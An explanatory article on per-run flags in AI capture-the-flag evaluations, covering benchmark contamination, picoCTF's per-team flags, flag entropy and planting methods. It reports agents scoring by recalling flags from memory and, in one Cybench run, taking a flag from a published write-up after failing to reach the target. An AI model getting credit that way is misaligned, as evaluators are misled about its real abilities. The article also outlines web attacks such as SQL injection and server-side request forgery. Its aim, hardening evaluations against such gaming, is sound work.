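# Per-run flags in AI cyber evaluations: how they work, what they stop a model from remembering, and what they leave open

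## What a flag proves, and why a fixed one can be remembered

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a security exercise with a deliberately vulnerable target, such as a website, a running program or an encrypted file. The target contains a secret string, the flag, and whoever submits it has solved the challenge. Flags usually come in a standard wrapper such as `flag{...}` so that players can recognise them. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) traces the competitions to the hacker convention DEF CON in 1993 and distinguishes two formats. In attack-defence contests, teams protect their own systems while attacking other teams' systems. Jeopardy contests offer separate challenges, each with its own flag. AI evaluations mostly use Jeopardy challenges because a program can mark the answers.

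The usual categories differ in what the player attacks and where the flag is. In a web challenge, the flag is on a server, and the player reaches it through a flaw in the site, such as a search box that passes its input straight to a database. Binary exploitation ("pwn") means attacking a running program, typically through a memory error. In a buffer overflow, input longer than the program expects overwrites neighbouring memory, and carefully chosen input lets the player take over the program and read the flag from its machine. In reverse engineering, the player works out what a compiled program does without its source code, and the flag is often inside the program. Cryptography challenges give the player encrypted data and the weak or badly implemented cipher used to encrypt it. In forensics challenges, the flag is in a damaged file, a memory dump or a recording of network traffic. Challenges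 that fit none of these categories are labelled "miscellaneous".

### How a run becomes a score

The player in an AI evaluation is an agent, which consists of a language model and a program that carries out the actions the model chooses, typically commands in a Linux terminal. The harness is the software that starts the target, connects the agent to it, records what happens and scores the result. Harnesses commonly put the target in a Docker container, an isolated environment that starts from a stored image, so that each attempt begins in the same state. A run is one agent's single attempt at one challenge, from a fresh environment to a score. The checker is the part of the harness that determines whether the run succeeded.

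Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023), in *InterCode*, set the cycle out formally. The agent receives an instruction in ordinary language. At each step $t$ it issues an action $a_t$, the environment executes the action, and the agent gets back an observation $o_{t+1}$, such as the text that a command printed. A special submit action ends the run and triggers a reward $r$. With $x$ for the submitted string and $f$ for the stored flag, the usual reward in a CTF challenge is

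$$r = 1 \text{ if } x = f, \qquad r = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

A model's score on a benchmark is the fraction of challenges with $r = 1$, and the formula does not include the actions or observations. InterCode could support a stricter checker, because its reward function can access the whole interaction history and the container, but for CTF tasks the harness only compares two strings.

Harnesses differ slightly in how they accept a flag. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026), which uses InterCode's tasks, lets an agent try again after submitting a wrong flag. Shao and colleagues give the model a flag-checking tool that it can call during the run. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) ends the task when the agent submits an answer, but also awards the point if the flag appears in a command's output, even if the agent never submits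 it.

Checking a flag is easy and objective, which explains much of the method's popularity. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) credits the hidden flags of one web benchmark with "eliminating false-positive ambiguity", on the ground that only a complete attack gives access to them. This assumes that the string exists nowhere except in the target. A matching flag proves that the agent had the string, but it proves an attack only if there was no other way to get it.

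### Four public benchmarks and their published answers

Four public benchmarks recur in this literature, and the answers to each, or directions for reaching them, are on the open web. Some of these are write-ups, which are published accounts of how someone solved a challenge and often include the flag.

InterCode-CTF, which Yang and colleagues introduced, has 100 tasks from picoCTF, a practice platform for high-school students. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports that each task consists of a problem statement and a "golden answer", and that the dataset is a file in a public GitHub repository. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, with one file per challenge that contains both the description and the correct flag. The harness builds the agent's prompt from the description and keeps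 the flag for the checker. This protects the flag during the run, but not from a model that was trained on the file.

NYU CTF Bench contains 200 challenges from the 2017 to 2023 editions of CSAW, New York University's annual security competition. Here too, each challenge has a metadata file containing the real flag, which the harness hides from the model, and the documentation tells users to clone the whole repository from GitHub. In CSAW's *Agentic Automated CTF* (2025), a contest for AI agents on 50 of these challenges, the organisers told entrants that the true flags were in the metadata, prohibited hardcoded answers, and threatened to disqualify anyone whose model had trained on leaked flags or solutions. But entrants could pay to use a commercial model, and people who do so can rarely know what it was trained on. Solutions can also appear in the records of earlier AI runs. Stanford AIMS's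 *NYU CTF Bench* dataset, for example, draws on 15 leaderboard submissions with released agent trajectories, which are step-by-step logs.

Cybench has 40 harder tasks from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. Zhang and colleagues chose the competitions partly for the quality of their write-ups, and the organisers had put challenges and solutions on GitHub. To show that it is solvable, each task comes with a solution script that prints the flag as its last line of output. The paper prints the flag of one task, MOTP, in full, so a model that trains on the paper trains on that answer. (The version of Cybench in Inspect Evals, a public library of AI evaluations, omits MOTP, but for licensing reasons.) Zhang and colleagues guarded against overlap with training data by choosing recent tasks, nearly half of them newer than the training data of almost all the models they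 tested, but this does not protect against overlap in models trained since then.

The XBOW validation benchmarks are 104 web challenges that the security company XBOW commissioned from penetration-testing firms, which break into systems with the owner's permission. When XBOW released them, Waisman (2024) argued in *XBOW validation benchmarks* that because the challenges were original, no model could be reciting them from its training data. That was a fair claim about tests run before the release, but it no longer held afterwards. Waisman evidently expected this, since he asked developers not to train on the files and pointed to a canary string in them, a unique marker that developers can use to filter them out. The announcement also links to a page of traces, XBOW's records of its own solutions. Each challenge runs as a small website, and the agents in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026),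 for example, received only its address.

### One challenge, two runs

Take an invented web challenge, Parcel Desk. The target is a parcel-tracking site on port 8080. Its database has one table for parcels and one for staff notes, and the only staff note is the flag, `flag{left_with_a_neighbour}`. The agent gets the site's address and one sentence: "The depot keeps a private note. Find it." An honest solve goes like this:

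1. The agent opens the page and finds a tracking form, which sends the parcel number to the path `/track`.
2. It submits a parcel number with a stray quotation mark. The site returns a database error, a sign that it pastes whatever the visitor types into a database query.
3. It submits an input that closes the intended query and adds another one, a technique with the name SQL injection. The added query asks for the list of tables, and the page prints `parcels` and `notes`.
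4. It uses the same trick to ask for the contents of `notes`. The page prints the flag.
5. It submits the flag. The checker compares the string with its stored copy, finds a match, and records a score of 1.

Suppose an agent is given Parcel Desk, and its model was trained on a write-up of the task that has the flag in the last paragraph. The harness starts the site and gives the agent the address and the sentence about the note. The agent submits `flag{left_with_a_neighbour}` as its first action. The strings match, so the score is 1. The web server's log shows four requests from the honest solve and none from the remembered one, but scoring doesn't use the log.

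Remembered flags can inflate a model's benchmark score. A model that can break into 40 of 100 targets and remembers the flags of 10 others scores 50%, the same as a model that can break into 50.

Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) audited the logs of 1,435 attempts at four benchmarks in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* and found real cases of agents recalling flags from memory. In one InterCode-CTF task, an agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro had to download a program and find the right option to run it with. Every download failed, so the agent never ran the program, but it called the challenge "well-known" and produced the correct flag. Such cases were rare (nine of 1,056 recovered flags came from memory), but this one still counted as a solve.

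In a related failure on Cybench, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target website, so it found the write-up in the competition organisers' GitHub repository and took the flag from there. A harness can prevent such lookups by cutting off the internet, but this does not remove what a model has already learned. In both runs, however, the agent got full marks for attacking a target it never reached, because the target's flag was the same one that somebody had once written down.

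### What there is to remember

The general name for the problem is contamination: the presence of a test's questions, solutions or answers in a model's training data. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes the result as a model that can recall the correct answer instead of solving the task. "The answer" covers several different things, however. A model that had read about Parcel Desk could have retained any of these:

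- **The flag string**, `flag{left_with_a_neighbour}`. Producing it from memory, without getting it from the target, is flag recall.
- **The method**: the tracking form is open to SQL injection, and the secret is in another table.
- **Concrete details**, such as the port, the path `/track` and the table name `notes`. In other challenges the detail might be a password or an offset, the distance in memory from a known point to a value that the exploit needs.
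- **A whole exploit script**, which sends the right requests in the right order and prints whatever comes back.

### Static, per-player, per-build and per-run flags

Parcel Desk has a static flag, which is the same in every copy and every run of the challenge. The alternatives differ in how often the flag changes, which determines who can still use an old one.

| Kind of flag | When the value changes | Who can reuse an old value |
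|---|---|---|
| Static | Never | Anyone who has seen it |
| Per-player | From one contestant to the next | The same contestant, on a later attempt |
| Per-build | When someone rebuilds the target's image with a new value | Any agent in a run from the old image |
| Per-run | At the start of every run | Nobody |

Per-player flags come from human competitions, where they expose players who share answers. They are less useful in an AI evaluation because, if the harness counts as a single contestant, an agent that attempts the same challenge five times may get the same flag each time. A per-run flag, sometimes called a dynamic flag, is new for each attempt, so no earlier attempt or document contains it. With a per-run flag in Parcel Desk, the agent that did the injection would still score 1, and the agent that submitted the old string would score 0.

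The line between per-build and per-run flags is easy to miss because the same files can produce either. In the XBOW challenges, *Mako* (2026) explains, a build script creates each Docker image and inserts the flag through a build argument, a value that the person or program running the build can set. The harness in *Mako* overrides that argument with a random flag on every run, so the flags are per-run. A laboratory that built the 104 images once, with equally random values, and then tested models on them for a month would have per-build flags. Its first runs would be safe from recall, but later ones would be safe only as long as no log from the earlier runs had reached the web, a training set or the agent's saved notes. If everyone who builds the images leaves the argument at the same fixed value, every copy carries the same static flag.

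## How human competitions came to give each player a different flag

Competition organisers had trouble with reused flags years before anyone tested language models on their challenges. If every team has the same flag, one team can solve a challenge and pass the answer to the rest. Schools have long dealt with the same problem by handing out multiple-choice exams with the questions in different orders. picoCTF, the student competition that InterCode's tasks come from, brought the idea to hacking contests on a large scale in 2014, and its organisers at Carnegie Mellon University measured how much copying it exposed.

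### One template, many instances

Burket, Chapman and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Problem Generation for Capture-the-Flag Competitions*, describe how picoCTF turned some of its challenges into templates. From each template a program produced many versions, called instances. A simple case is the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter of a message the same number of places along the alphabet. For each instance of this challenge, the server:

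1. generated a new flag;
2. added it to the end of the message "thesecretpassphraseis";
3. picked one of the 26 possible shifts at random and encrypted the message with it.

In the first prototype, the server created an instance whenever a player unlocked a challenge, so every team's version was unique. This became too slow as the number of players grew. The organisers instead made 100 instances of each challenge in advance and assigned teams to them at random. Two teams could get the same flag, but a flag copied from another team was wrong 99 times in 100.

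According to the developer documentation for picoCTF's publicly released competition software, flags belong to individual instances of a problem rather than to the problem itself. A template can also vary other details, such as the buffer size in a buffer overflow challenge, so that an exploit written for one instance fails on another.

Generated instances introduced new kinds of mistakes. A challenge called ZOR encrypted its message by combining every byte with one secret byte, chosen at random. In one of the 100 instances that byte was zero, which leaves a message unchanged, so the teams with that instance could read the flag without decrypting it. In another challenge, a bug in the marking code cut the last letter off any submission ending in "t" or "d", so the site rejected correct answers to about one instance in 13. The organisers had solved several instances of each challenge before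 the contest without noticing either problem.

### Catching a copied flag

Giving teams different flags also helps reveal copying. If a team assigned to instance 1 submits the flag for instance 2, it probably got that flag from somebody else. Burket and colleagues used this to measure sharing in the 2014 competition, in which 3,185 eligible teams of middle and high school students had 12 days to work on 66 challenges, ten of which came from templates.

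The teams submitted 127,412 flags to those ten challenges, and 16,604 were correct. Another 1,081 (0.84% of all submissions) were wrong for the team that sent them but right for a different instance. Many of these were repeated tries, and counting each team once per challenge leaves 530 cases from 460 teams, or 14% of the teams. In 68% of the cases, the team later solved the challenge, which Burket and colleagues took as a sign that students who copied were still interested in the problem.

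The rates behind that average vary widely. Nearly 99% of the teams caught on the easiest challenge later solved it, compared with 25% on a harder one called Repeated XOR. A later correct answer doesn't prove that the team worked alone, since a friend may have explained the method. Burket and colleagues acknowledge that new flags don't stop this.

The count of 530 copied flags is approximate. It leaves out teams that copied from another team with the same instance, but at odds of 1 in 100, that should add only about five cases. False alarms are a bigger worry. A challenge called Substitution, whose flags were the names of Disney songs, produced 165 of the 530 cases. The decrypted text had no spaces, and most students typed the title without them. Burket and colleagues suspect word of mouth, because copied answers were four times more likely to contain spaces at first ("let it go"). But a team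 that had worked out that the answer was a Disney song could have guessed the wrong one, and would probably have typed the spaces too. The challenge No Comment produced only three cases. Its flag contained 40 random-looking characters, which nobody could guess or easily read out to a friend.

Burket and colleagues traced three quarters of the cases to a likely source. Most of these involved another team at the same school. Some of those were innocent, because students who had played in class later formed a new team and reused flags they had found themselves. The rest came from public leaks. Five days into the contest, a player began posting solution videos on YouTube, and one showed the flag `flag_2238`. Submissions of that flag by teams with other instances then rose sharply. For Repeated XOR, a student asked for help on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and other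 users eventually posted the flag. Of the 56 cases on that challenge, 47 involved that flag.

A leaked flag also helps to identify the leaker. With $N$ teams spread evenly over $n$ instances, one leaked flag narrows the search to about $N/n$ teams, and flags from $k$ different challenges narrow it to about

$$\frac{N}{n^k}.$$

In picoCTF 2014, one leaked flag narrowed the source to about 32 suspects, and a second from the same person would usually have identified them. The organisers mostly just wrote to the players responsible, who took the flags down. The organisers locked accounts only in extreme cases. In *The Motivation And Design Behind Autogenerated Challenges*, the security company ForAllSecure recommends using different flags to trace leaks, and adds that organisers can replace a leaked flag by regenerating the challenge.

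Per-team flags are best at detecting sharing when players don't know the flags differ, because a team that knows has little reason to submit another team's flag. But they prevent sharing whether or not players know, and picoCTF kept the system. *pico-Boo!* (Owens, Fulton et al., 2019) reports that the competition still used generated instances in 2018, when it had grown to 27,221 participants.

### Hack The Box and the write-up problem

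Hack The Box is a training platform where players break into practice machines and submit the flags they find there. Unlike a 12-day contest, it keeps machines in play for months, which leaves plenty of time for flags to circulate. It introduced changing flags in March 2020, according to a write-up collection's notice that a player quoted in the forum thread *So how do we protect write ups now?*. The blog page *how to unlock walkthroughs* explains that a machine's flags change whenever it resets and that the site refuses the old ones.

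The notice described the new flags as "different for every user", but other players described flags tied to a machine. In *Official Academy Discussion*, one player explained that flags should change after every reset and differ between the VPN servers players connect through. Another player in that thread had a flag rejected about three hours after finding it. An honest player could therefore submit an old flag by being slow, so an old flag on Hack The Box is weaker evidence of cheating than a flag from the wrong instance is in picoCTF. In the thread *Integrity of Hack The Box*, a player asked whether the site would distinguish an old flag from an ordinary wrong answer, and whether it would ban anyone for submitting an old flag.

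In an announcement that a player quoted in *Dynamic Root Flags To be Introduced?*, Hack The Box said it would check network records as well as flags, and whether a player had ever started or downloaded a challenge. It would watch for players who solved a machine without interacting with it, but would not block them. The same check would expose the remembered solve of Parcel Desk, in which the agent submitted the flag without sending the site any requests.

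People who wrote up their solutions to active machines had been locking the write-ups with the machine's final flag as the password, so that only players who had solved the machine could read them. This stopped working as soon as the flags began to change. Hack The Box suggested using the hash of the administrator's password instead. The hash is the scrambled form in which the machine stores the password, and it stays the same after a reset.

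Players soon saw that changing flags didn't stop people from cheating with write-ups. One pointed out in *So how do we protect write ups now?* that people could share the hash, open the write-up and follow it to the current flag, and reported that people on flag-sharing forums had moved on to sharing write-ups. A defender of the change replied that it would still discourage "easy cheating", and that anyone following a write-up had to carry out the steps and might learn something. Both sides agreed that a changing flag makes a cheat repeat somebody else's attack instead of pasting in a string.

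Hack The Box kept fixed flags for its standalone challenges. In a later thread, *Randomize flags per challenge instance*, a player complained that Starting Point, the platform's machines for beginners, also had fixed flags. The walkthroughs that come with these machines usually print the flag, so people can finish a machine without attacking anything. The player suggested generating a random flag whenever a machine starts. Someone replied that the flags were fixed deliberately, because changing them would annoy people who spread a challenge over several sittings and would be difficult where the flag is inside a compiled program or a forensics file. They also said nobody treated a completed beginner machine as a sign of skill. That last argument is reasonable for a tutorial, but it doesn't apply to an AI benchmark, whose scores are meant to measure skill.

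### Copying from a person and remembering a document

Competitions often benefit from keeping each player's flag the same throughout. Players can leave a challenge and come back to it, and organisers can match a leaked flag to the team that received it. According to rCTF's *Flag providers*, the rCTF competition software creates a team's flag on first delivery and keeps it afterwards. ForAllSecure's generator can rebuild a broken challenge during a contest without changing its flags.

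In an AI evaluation, by contrast, a leaked flag usually reaches the model through a document published before its training, and identifying the publisher does not remove the flag from the model. A flag that only one laboratory's agent received becomes unsafe once the laboratory publishes its logs and a developer trains a new model on them. One flag per player can be enough for a competition, but an evaluation needs a flag that did not exist when the model was trained. A per-run flag meets that need without anyone having to track what has been published.

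picoCTF's method of detection does carry over. A harness that keeps a list of a challenge's old flags can recognise one when an agent submits it. If the agent had no internet access and the old flag was nowhere in its environment, the likely explanation is memory. The signal is less clean than in a school competition, though, because a student who copies a flag normally has all of it, while a model may remember only a piece. *Reveree* (2026), a study of AI agents that reverse-engineer programs, found that models could reproduce some picoCTF flags exactly and more of them in part. A checker that looks only for complete old flags would miss the partial ones.

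### How a benchmark undid picoCTF's protection

InterCode-CTF shows how easily a changing flag can become a fixed one. *Language Agents as Hackers* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) describes how two members of the team solved problems on picoCTF's website, saved the files they had been given, and solved each problem again inside a Docker container to check that it still worked. They collected 100 problems in six hours. This was efficient, but it copied only one instance of each problem, not the generator that produces instances with different flags.

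One of their examples is a 2021 challenge in which the player recovers a text file from a disk image. The flag starts with "forensicator novice", spelled with digits in place of some letters, and ends in eight characters, which are `f5565e7b` in the benchmark. A solution published in *PicoCTF 2021 Writeups* has the same beginning but ends in `69ab1dc8`. Two solutions by different authors on CTFtime, a site that collects write-ups, both end in `0d9d9ecb`, as one would expect if picoCTF was still assigning players to a limited pool of instances.

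During the competition, these differences meant that a player who copied the flag from one of the write-ups would have failed unless they had the same instance as its author. The differences would also have protected InterCode from a model that had learned the flag only from those write-ups, since it would have given most of the flag correctly but got the ending wrong. Publishing the benchmark removed this protection, because the paper prints the full flag, the public dataset stores it as the answer, and every harness that uses the dataset checks for the same eight characters.

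The copied instances are still in use. Inspect Evals runs 78 of the 100 challenges that Yang and colleagues collected, and *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* scored its agents against the stored flags in September 2026. Fixing the disk-image challenge would require putting a new flag in both the image and the stored answer. If only the stored answer changed, an agent that found the old flag in the image would get no credit.

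## Generating a flag and planting it in the target

To give Parcel Desk a per-run flag, the harness has to make a new string before each attempt, put it in the staff notes where the old one was, and clear it away afterwards. In outline:

```
value  = secure_random_hex(32)               # draw
flag   = "flag{" + value + "}"               # format
target = prepare(parcel_desk, note = flag)   # place
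start(target)                                # start
if ready(target) and planted(target, flag):
    score = run_agent(target.address)
else:
    void_run()
destroy(target, disks = True)                # destroy
```

Generating the flag requires a random generator designed for secrets, which every modern operating system provides. A programming language's ordinary random function computes its output from a seed, and programs often take that seed from the clock. If the seed is the time in seconds, an agent that knows the date has only 86,400 seeds to try, however long the flag is.

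The characters inside the wrapper have to pass through the target unchanged. According to *Dynamic Flag*, part of the documentation for the competition platform GZCTF, early versions used characters such as `$`, `@` and `!` in flags, but the developers removed them because they caused injection problems in real challenges. For example, a command line may treat `$` as the start of a variable name. Hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f) avoid this problem.

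Targets also take time to start. The harness in *Mako* looks up the site's port, waits until the site answers web requests, and only then starts the agent. pwnkit's *XBEN-099 root cause investigation* describes a harness that didn't wait long enough. pwnkit is a security-testing tool that its developers run on the XBOW challenges. Its harness gave up on one challenge after 60 seconds, but the challenge's database had a health check that ran only every 30 seconds, so the database had about one chance to pass. The results file listed the challenge as not passed, next to a start-up error. Counting such a run as a failure would lower an agent's score even though the site never became available.

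Mako's harness ends each run with the command `docker compose down -v`, which deletes the containers and, with the `-v` option, their stored data. In a challenge like Parcel Desk, leftover data would carry the last run's flag into the next run, because standard database images run their set-up scripts only when their storage is empty. An agent could then solve the challenge and submit the flag it found, only for the checker to reject it.

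### How many guesses a flag withstands

A flag with $H$ bits of entropy is one of $2^H$ equally likely values. An agent that makes $k$ different guesses therefore succeeds with probability

$$P = \frac{k}{2^H},$$

and if some guesses repeat, the chance is slightly lower. Common flag formats differ enormously in $H$:

| Flag format | Entropy | Chance with 1,000 guesses | Chance with 1 million guesses |
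|---|---|---|---|
| 32 random hexadecimal characters (*Mako*) | 128 bits | 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁵ | 1 in 3.4 × 10³² |
| Random UUID (GZCTF's default) | 122 bits | 1 in 5.3 × 10³³ | 1 in 5.3 × 10³⁰ |
| Phrase with a ten-character random tail (rCTF) | 40 bits | 1 in 1.1 billion | 1 in 1.1 million |
| Phrase with varied spelling, at GZCTF's minimum | 32 bits | 1 in 4.3 million | 1 in 4,300 |
| Phrase with varied spelling, at rCTF's minimum | 20 bits | 1 in 1,049 | 95% |

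Each random hexadecimal character adds four bits. A UUID, a standard format for unique identifiers (called a GUID in GZCTF), also has 32 hexadecimal digits. Six of its 128 bits are fixed to mark the type of UUID, but this makes no practical difference.

*Mako* gives $2^{-128}$ as the upper limit on the chance that a run counts as a success when the target never produced the flag. That limit is strictly for a single guess, but the chance would still be negligible after a million guesses. The calculation covers only guessing, so it doesn't account for an agent that finds the flag in a file somebody forgot to delete.

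The last two rows of the table come from human competitions, where organisers like flags that are readable phrases, often with a joke or a hint about the method. They create different versions by swapping letters for digits or capitals. In one of rCTF's examples, "this base" becomes `7hi5_B4se` in one team's flag and `th15_bas3` in another's. Each letter that can change adds one random bit, and rCTF requires at least 20 such letters, which gives at least $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, spellings. Parcel Desk's phrase, "left with a neighbour", has only 18 letters, so by default rCTF would leave it unchanged and append ten random hexadecimal characters, as in `flag{left_with_a_neighbour_8d21f0c36e}`.

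GZCTF has a formula for the entropy of a respelled phrase:

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 m_i,$$

where $m_i$ is the number of forms that character $i$ can take. A character with two possible forms adds one bit, and one with four adds two. (The documentation sets $m_i$ to 0 for characters that never change, which can't be meant literally because 0 has no logarithm. They simply add no bits.) GZCTF wants a total of at least 32 bits, which takes 32 letters with two forms each, or 21 letters with three.

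These figures already assume that the agent knows the phrase. A model that has read a write-up of the Parcel Desk variant above may remember `flag{left_with_a_neighbour_`, but it still has to guess the ten characters that follow. If the phrase is respelled, the model knows the words but not the spelling, and the spelling from the write-up has about a one in a million chance of being right at rCTF's minimum. The length of a flag is therefore a poor guide to its strength, because only the part that no document can contain adds entropy. The same is true of a fixed pool of flags, where someone who had collected the flags from all 100 instances of a picoCTF challenge would have only $\log_2 100$, or 6.6, bits left to guess.

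Twenty bits are enough against a model that submits one remembered string, but not against a script that tries every spelling. The script needs a way to test its guesses, and a harness can provide one by accident. A flag-checking tool with no limit on attempts would let the script do this. So would a checker that searches command output for the flag, as Cybench's does, because each spelling the script prints counts as a guess unless the harness cuts off long output. A hash of the flag in a file that the agent can read is worse, because a computer can hash a million candidates in about a second and look for the match. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) uses a language model to write the build files for its challenges and instructs the model not to copy files with flag hashes into the image.

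Some harnesses penalize wrong guesses. *unix-ctf* (Bradway, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2026) generates training tasks in which an agent searches a Linux system for hidden flags. By default, the agent earns 15 points for a flag and loses one point for each wrong submission. But the flags contain 8 to 16 bytes in hexadecimal, or 64 to 128 bits if all the bytes are random, so guessing would be hopeless even without the penalty. Since an agent doesn't need flags to be amusing, an AI evaluation has little reason to use ones that are easier to guess.

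### Random values and computed values

Instead of drawing a random value, a harness can compute one from a secret key. The usual tool is HMAC, a function that combines a key with a message and returns a fixed-length string that nobody without the key can predict. The harness could take the first 32 hexadecimal characters of

$$\mathrm{HMAC}(K,\ \text{run id}:\text{challenge id}),$$

where $K$ is the key. The run id makes the flag new for every attempt, and the challenge id keeps two challenges in the same run from sharing a flag. Even the colon has a purpose. Without it, run 1 of challenge 12 and run 11 of challenge 2 would both produce the message "112" and get the same flag.

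Computing each flag from a key and the run id lets the harness recompute any flag later, so it does not have to store a list. But anyone who gets the key can compute the flag of every past and future run, whereas a leaked random flag affects only one run. Run ids must also never repeat. If someone reinstalls the harness with the old key and the numbering restarts at 1, it will generate the old flags again.

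Competition platforms use versions of this method, but usually without a run id. GZCTF hashes a team's token, a secret salt and the challenge's number with SHA-256, then uses 12 characters from the middle of the result, which have 48 bits of entropy for a player who doesn't know the salt. The team's flag for a given challenge never changes, so this is a per-player flag. ForAllSecure's generator derives all its randomness from a global secret, the challenge's name and the instance number. Organisers can replace every flag for the next competition by changing the secret.

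The method is useless without the secret. pwnkit's build file sets the flag of each XBOW challenge to the SHA-256 hash of the benchmark's name. The resulting 64 characters look random, and stronger than any flag in the table above. But the name is public and the hash function has no key, so anyone who knows the rule can compute the flag with a single command, and for them its entropy is zero. The flag is also the same in every run, so a model that has seen it in an old log doesn't need the rule. A researcher can't detect the problem by looking at one flag, but building the target twice and comparing the flags would reveal it.

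### Build, start or connection

A harness can insert the flag into a target's Docker image, or wait until a container starts from that image.

The XBOW challenges take their flags as build arguments. Each challenge's build instructions put the flag into a file, a database script or wherever else the puzzle needs it, which makes it part of the image. Replacing the container doesn't change the flag, so if a laboratory builds an image once and keeps using it, the flag is in effect static.

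*Mako* avoids this by rebuilding the target for every run. Each build has to work, however, and old images break over time. The developers had to repair about 42 of the 104 XBOW challenges before they would build or run on their Apple computers. Build time is less of a problem because Docker can reuse the results of earlier steps. If the flag is added near the end of the build instructions, only the last few steps have to run again.

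A flag passed as a build argument can also leak. Docker's *Build variables* warns against using build arguments for secrets because they may remain in the image's metadata and history. An agent that can reach the target only through its website can't read these records. But some evaluations give the agent the target's files to study the source code, and if those files include the finished image, the agent may find the flag in its metadata or history.

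Inserting the flag when the container starts lets one image serve any number of runs. GZCTF passes the flag to the container as an environment variable, a named value that programs in the container can read. A start-up script can write the flag to its intended location and clear the variable before launching the vulnerable program. If the script doesn't clear the variable, the program inherits it, and any error page that lists the program's settings will show the flag. In most challenges this is an unintended leak, but in one XBOW challenge the environment is the intended hiding place, and the agent in *Mako* had to take over the site to read it.

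Bradway and colleagues insert flags later still, into a container that is already running. Their generator hides eight flags in each container, using a different operating system feature for each flag. One technique attaches the flag to a file as an extended attribute, a label that doesn't appear in a normal directory listing or a text search of the file. For each flag, the generator copies a small planting script into the container, runs it with the new value, and deletes it so that the agent can't read the answer in the script.

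A language model wrote these scripts, and Bradway and colleagues tested every one with a new flag in a new directory. The planting script had to run without errors, a search of the directory had to find no plain copy of the flag, and a second script had to recover the flag. Of the 693 pairs of scripts that reached this test, 656 passed. The main fault it caught was a script with the original directory or flag hardcoded. Without the test, a script with a hardcoded flag would have kept planting that flag while the harness generated a new one each time.

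The last option is to create the flag when the player connects. A write-up on CTFtime describes a competition server that started a separate container for every connection and shut it down after ten minutes. A server like this could plant a new flag each time. For a challenge too complicated to copy for every team, GZCTF suggests a single shared server that takes the team's token, checks it, and computes the flag from it. An AI harness could do the same with a token for each run. Agents often disconnect and reconnect, and the token would give them the same flag each time. If every connection had a new random flag instead, the checker would have to accept flags that an agent found before losing its connection.

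*PACEbench* (2025), a benchmark built on real software vulnerabilities, describes planting the flag even later, in a file or a database entry, "upon successful exploitation". A flag that doesn't exist until the attack has worked can't leak beforehand. But the target then needs a mechanism to detect a successful attack, and a mistake in that mechanism could leave a successful agent without a flag.

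### Putting the flag where only the attack reaches

Where the flag goes determines what its recovery proves. In a talk at the Black Hat security conference in 2025, Dolan-Gavitt, in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, matched hiding places to types of attack. Dolan-Gavitt works at XBOW, which plants flags in real software to check whether its agents have found genuine vulnerabilities. The company uses three places that a program can fill automatically:

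- **A file**, usually `/flag.txt`, outside the folder that the web server publishes. An agent can get it by making the site read arbitrary files or run commands.
- **A database table** that the site never displays. This tests for SQL injection, the attack that works on Parcel Desk.
- **An internal web server** that only the target can reach. The agent has to make the target fetch the page on its behalf, an attack called server-side request forgery.

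An agent used the internal server to find a previously unknown flaw in Apache Druid, a database system. One of Druid's pages forwarded requests to another part of the system and built the forwarding address by joining pieces of text. The agent added `@internal-web/flag.txt` to the page's address. In a web address, anything between the `//` and an `@` counts as login details, so Druid treated the intended destination as login details and fetched the flag from the internal server.

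XBOW's *Validate results with canary tokens* explains how customers can plant such flags themselves. It tells them to make the flag file readable by every user on the machine, because an agent that breaks in through a low-privilege program might otherwise be unable to open it. For SQL injection, two commands create a table named `xbflag` and insert the flag. XBOW also tells customers to confirm that the flag is in place before testing starts, to keep it out of logs, error messages and any source code they hand over, and to replace it after each assessment.

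For some flaws, the flag's location has to suit the application. If a site lets one customer see another's private data, the flag belongs in a private field of another customer's account, and a person usually has to put it there. XBEN-099, the challenge that gave pwnkit trouble, works this way. The flag appears only on the first user's profile page, and the agent has to reconstruct that user's 24-character identifier from clues on other pages.

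Agents often find an easier way in, so Dolan-Gavitt advises closing every port that the test doesn't need and changing default passwords, since many "solves" otherwise consist of logging in as the administrator. Finding a flag in a readable file shows that the agent could read files, but not that it could run commands. To test for the latter, challenge authors sometimes lock the file and supply a small program that prints it, so that the agent has to run the program. Some home storage systems are designed to let users read any file, so finding a flag there reveals no flaw. Flags also work only for attacks that expose information, because an attack that crashes a site or deletes its data gives the agent nothing to submit.

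When a run involves several targets, each needs its own flag. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that diverts AI attackers from a real web application to an isolated copy with a different secret. In a check on 20 tasks, the real application's grader always accepted the real secret and never accepted the copy's, so the researchers could tell which application an agent had broken into.

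### When the flag is part of the puzzle

In web and binary exploitation challenges, the flag is usually separate from the flaw, so the harness can replace the flag in a file or database table without changing the vulnerable program. In other categories, the player receives a file with the flag embedded in it, so a new flag requires a new file.

*Capture the Flags* (2026) uses the example of Dynastic, a Cybench cryptography task that gives the player an encrypted message and the code that encrypted it. The code leaves the first letter where it is, moves the second one place along the alphabet, the third two places, and so on, so `PARCEL` becomes `PBTFIQ`. To change the flag, the harness has to encrypt the message again, which is easy because the code is available. The flag's format also matters because the cipher leaves digits unchanged. In a flag made of random hexadecimal characters, about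 ten in every 16 would be readable without decryption. A string of 28 random capital letters would avoid this and still have about 131 bits of entropy.

The same applies to a flag in a disk image or a compiled program. ForAllSecure notes that replacing such a flag by hand can be impractical but is trivial if a template generates the whole challenge. picoCTF's challenge manager, cmgr, works this way, according to its *custom Challenge Type*. For each build, cmgr supplies a suggested flag and a seed for any other random choices. The challenge author's build instructions must then produce an archive of the files players will download and a record of the flag hidden in them.

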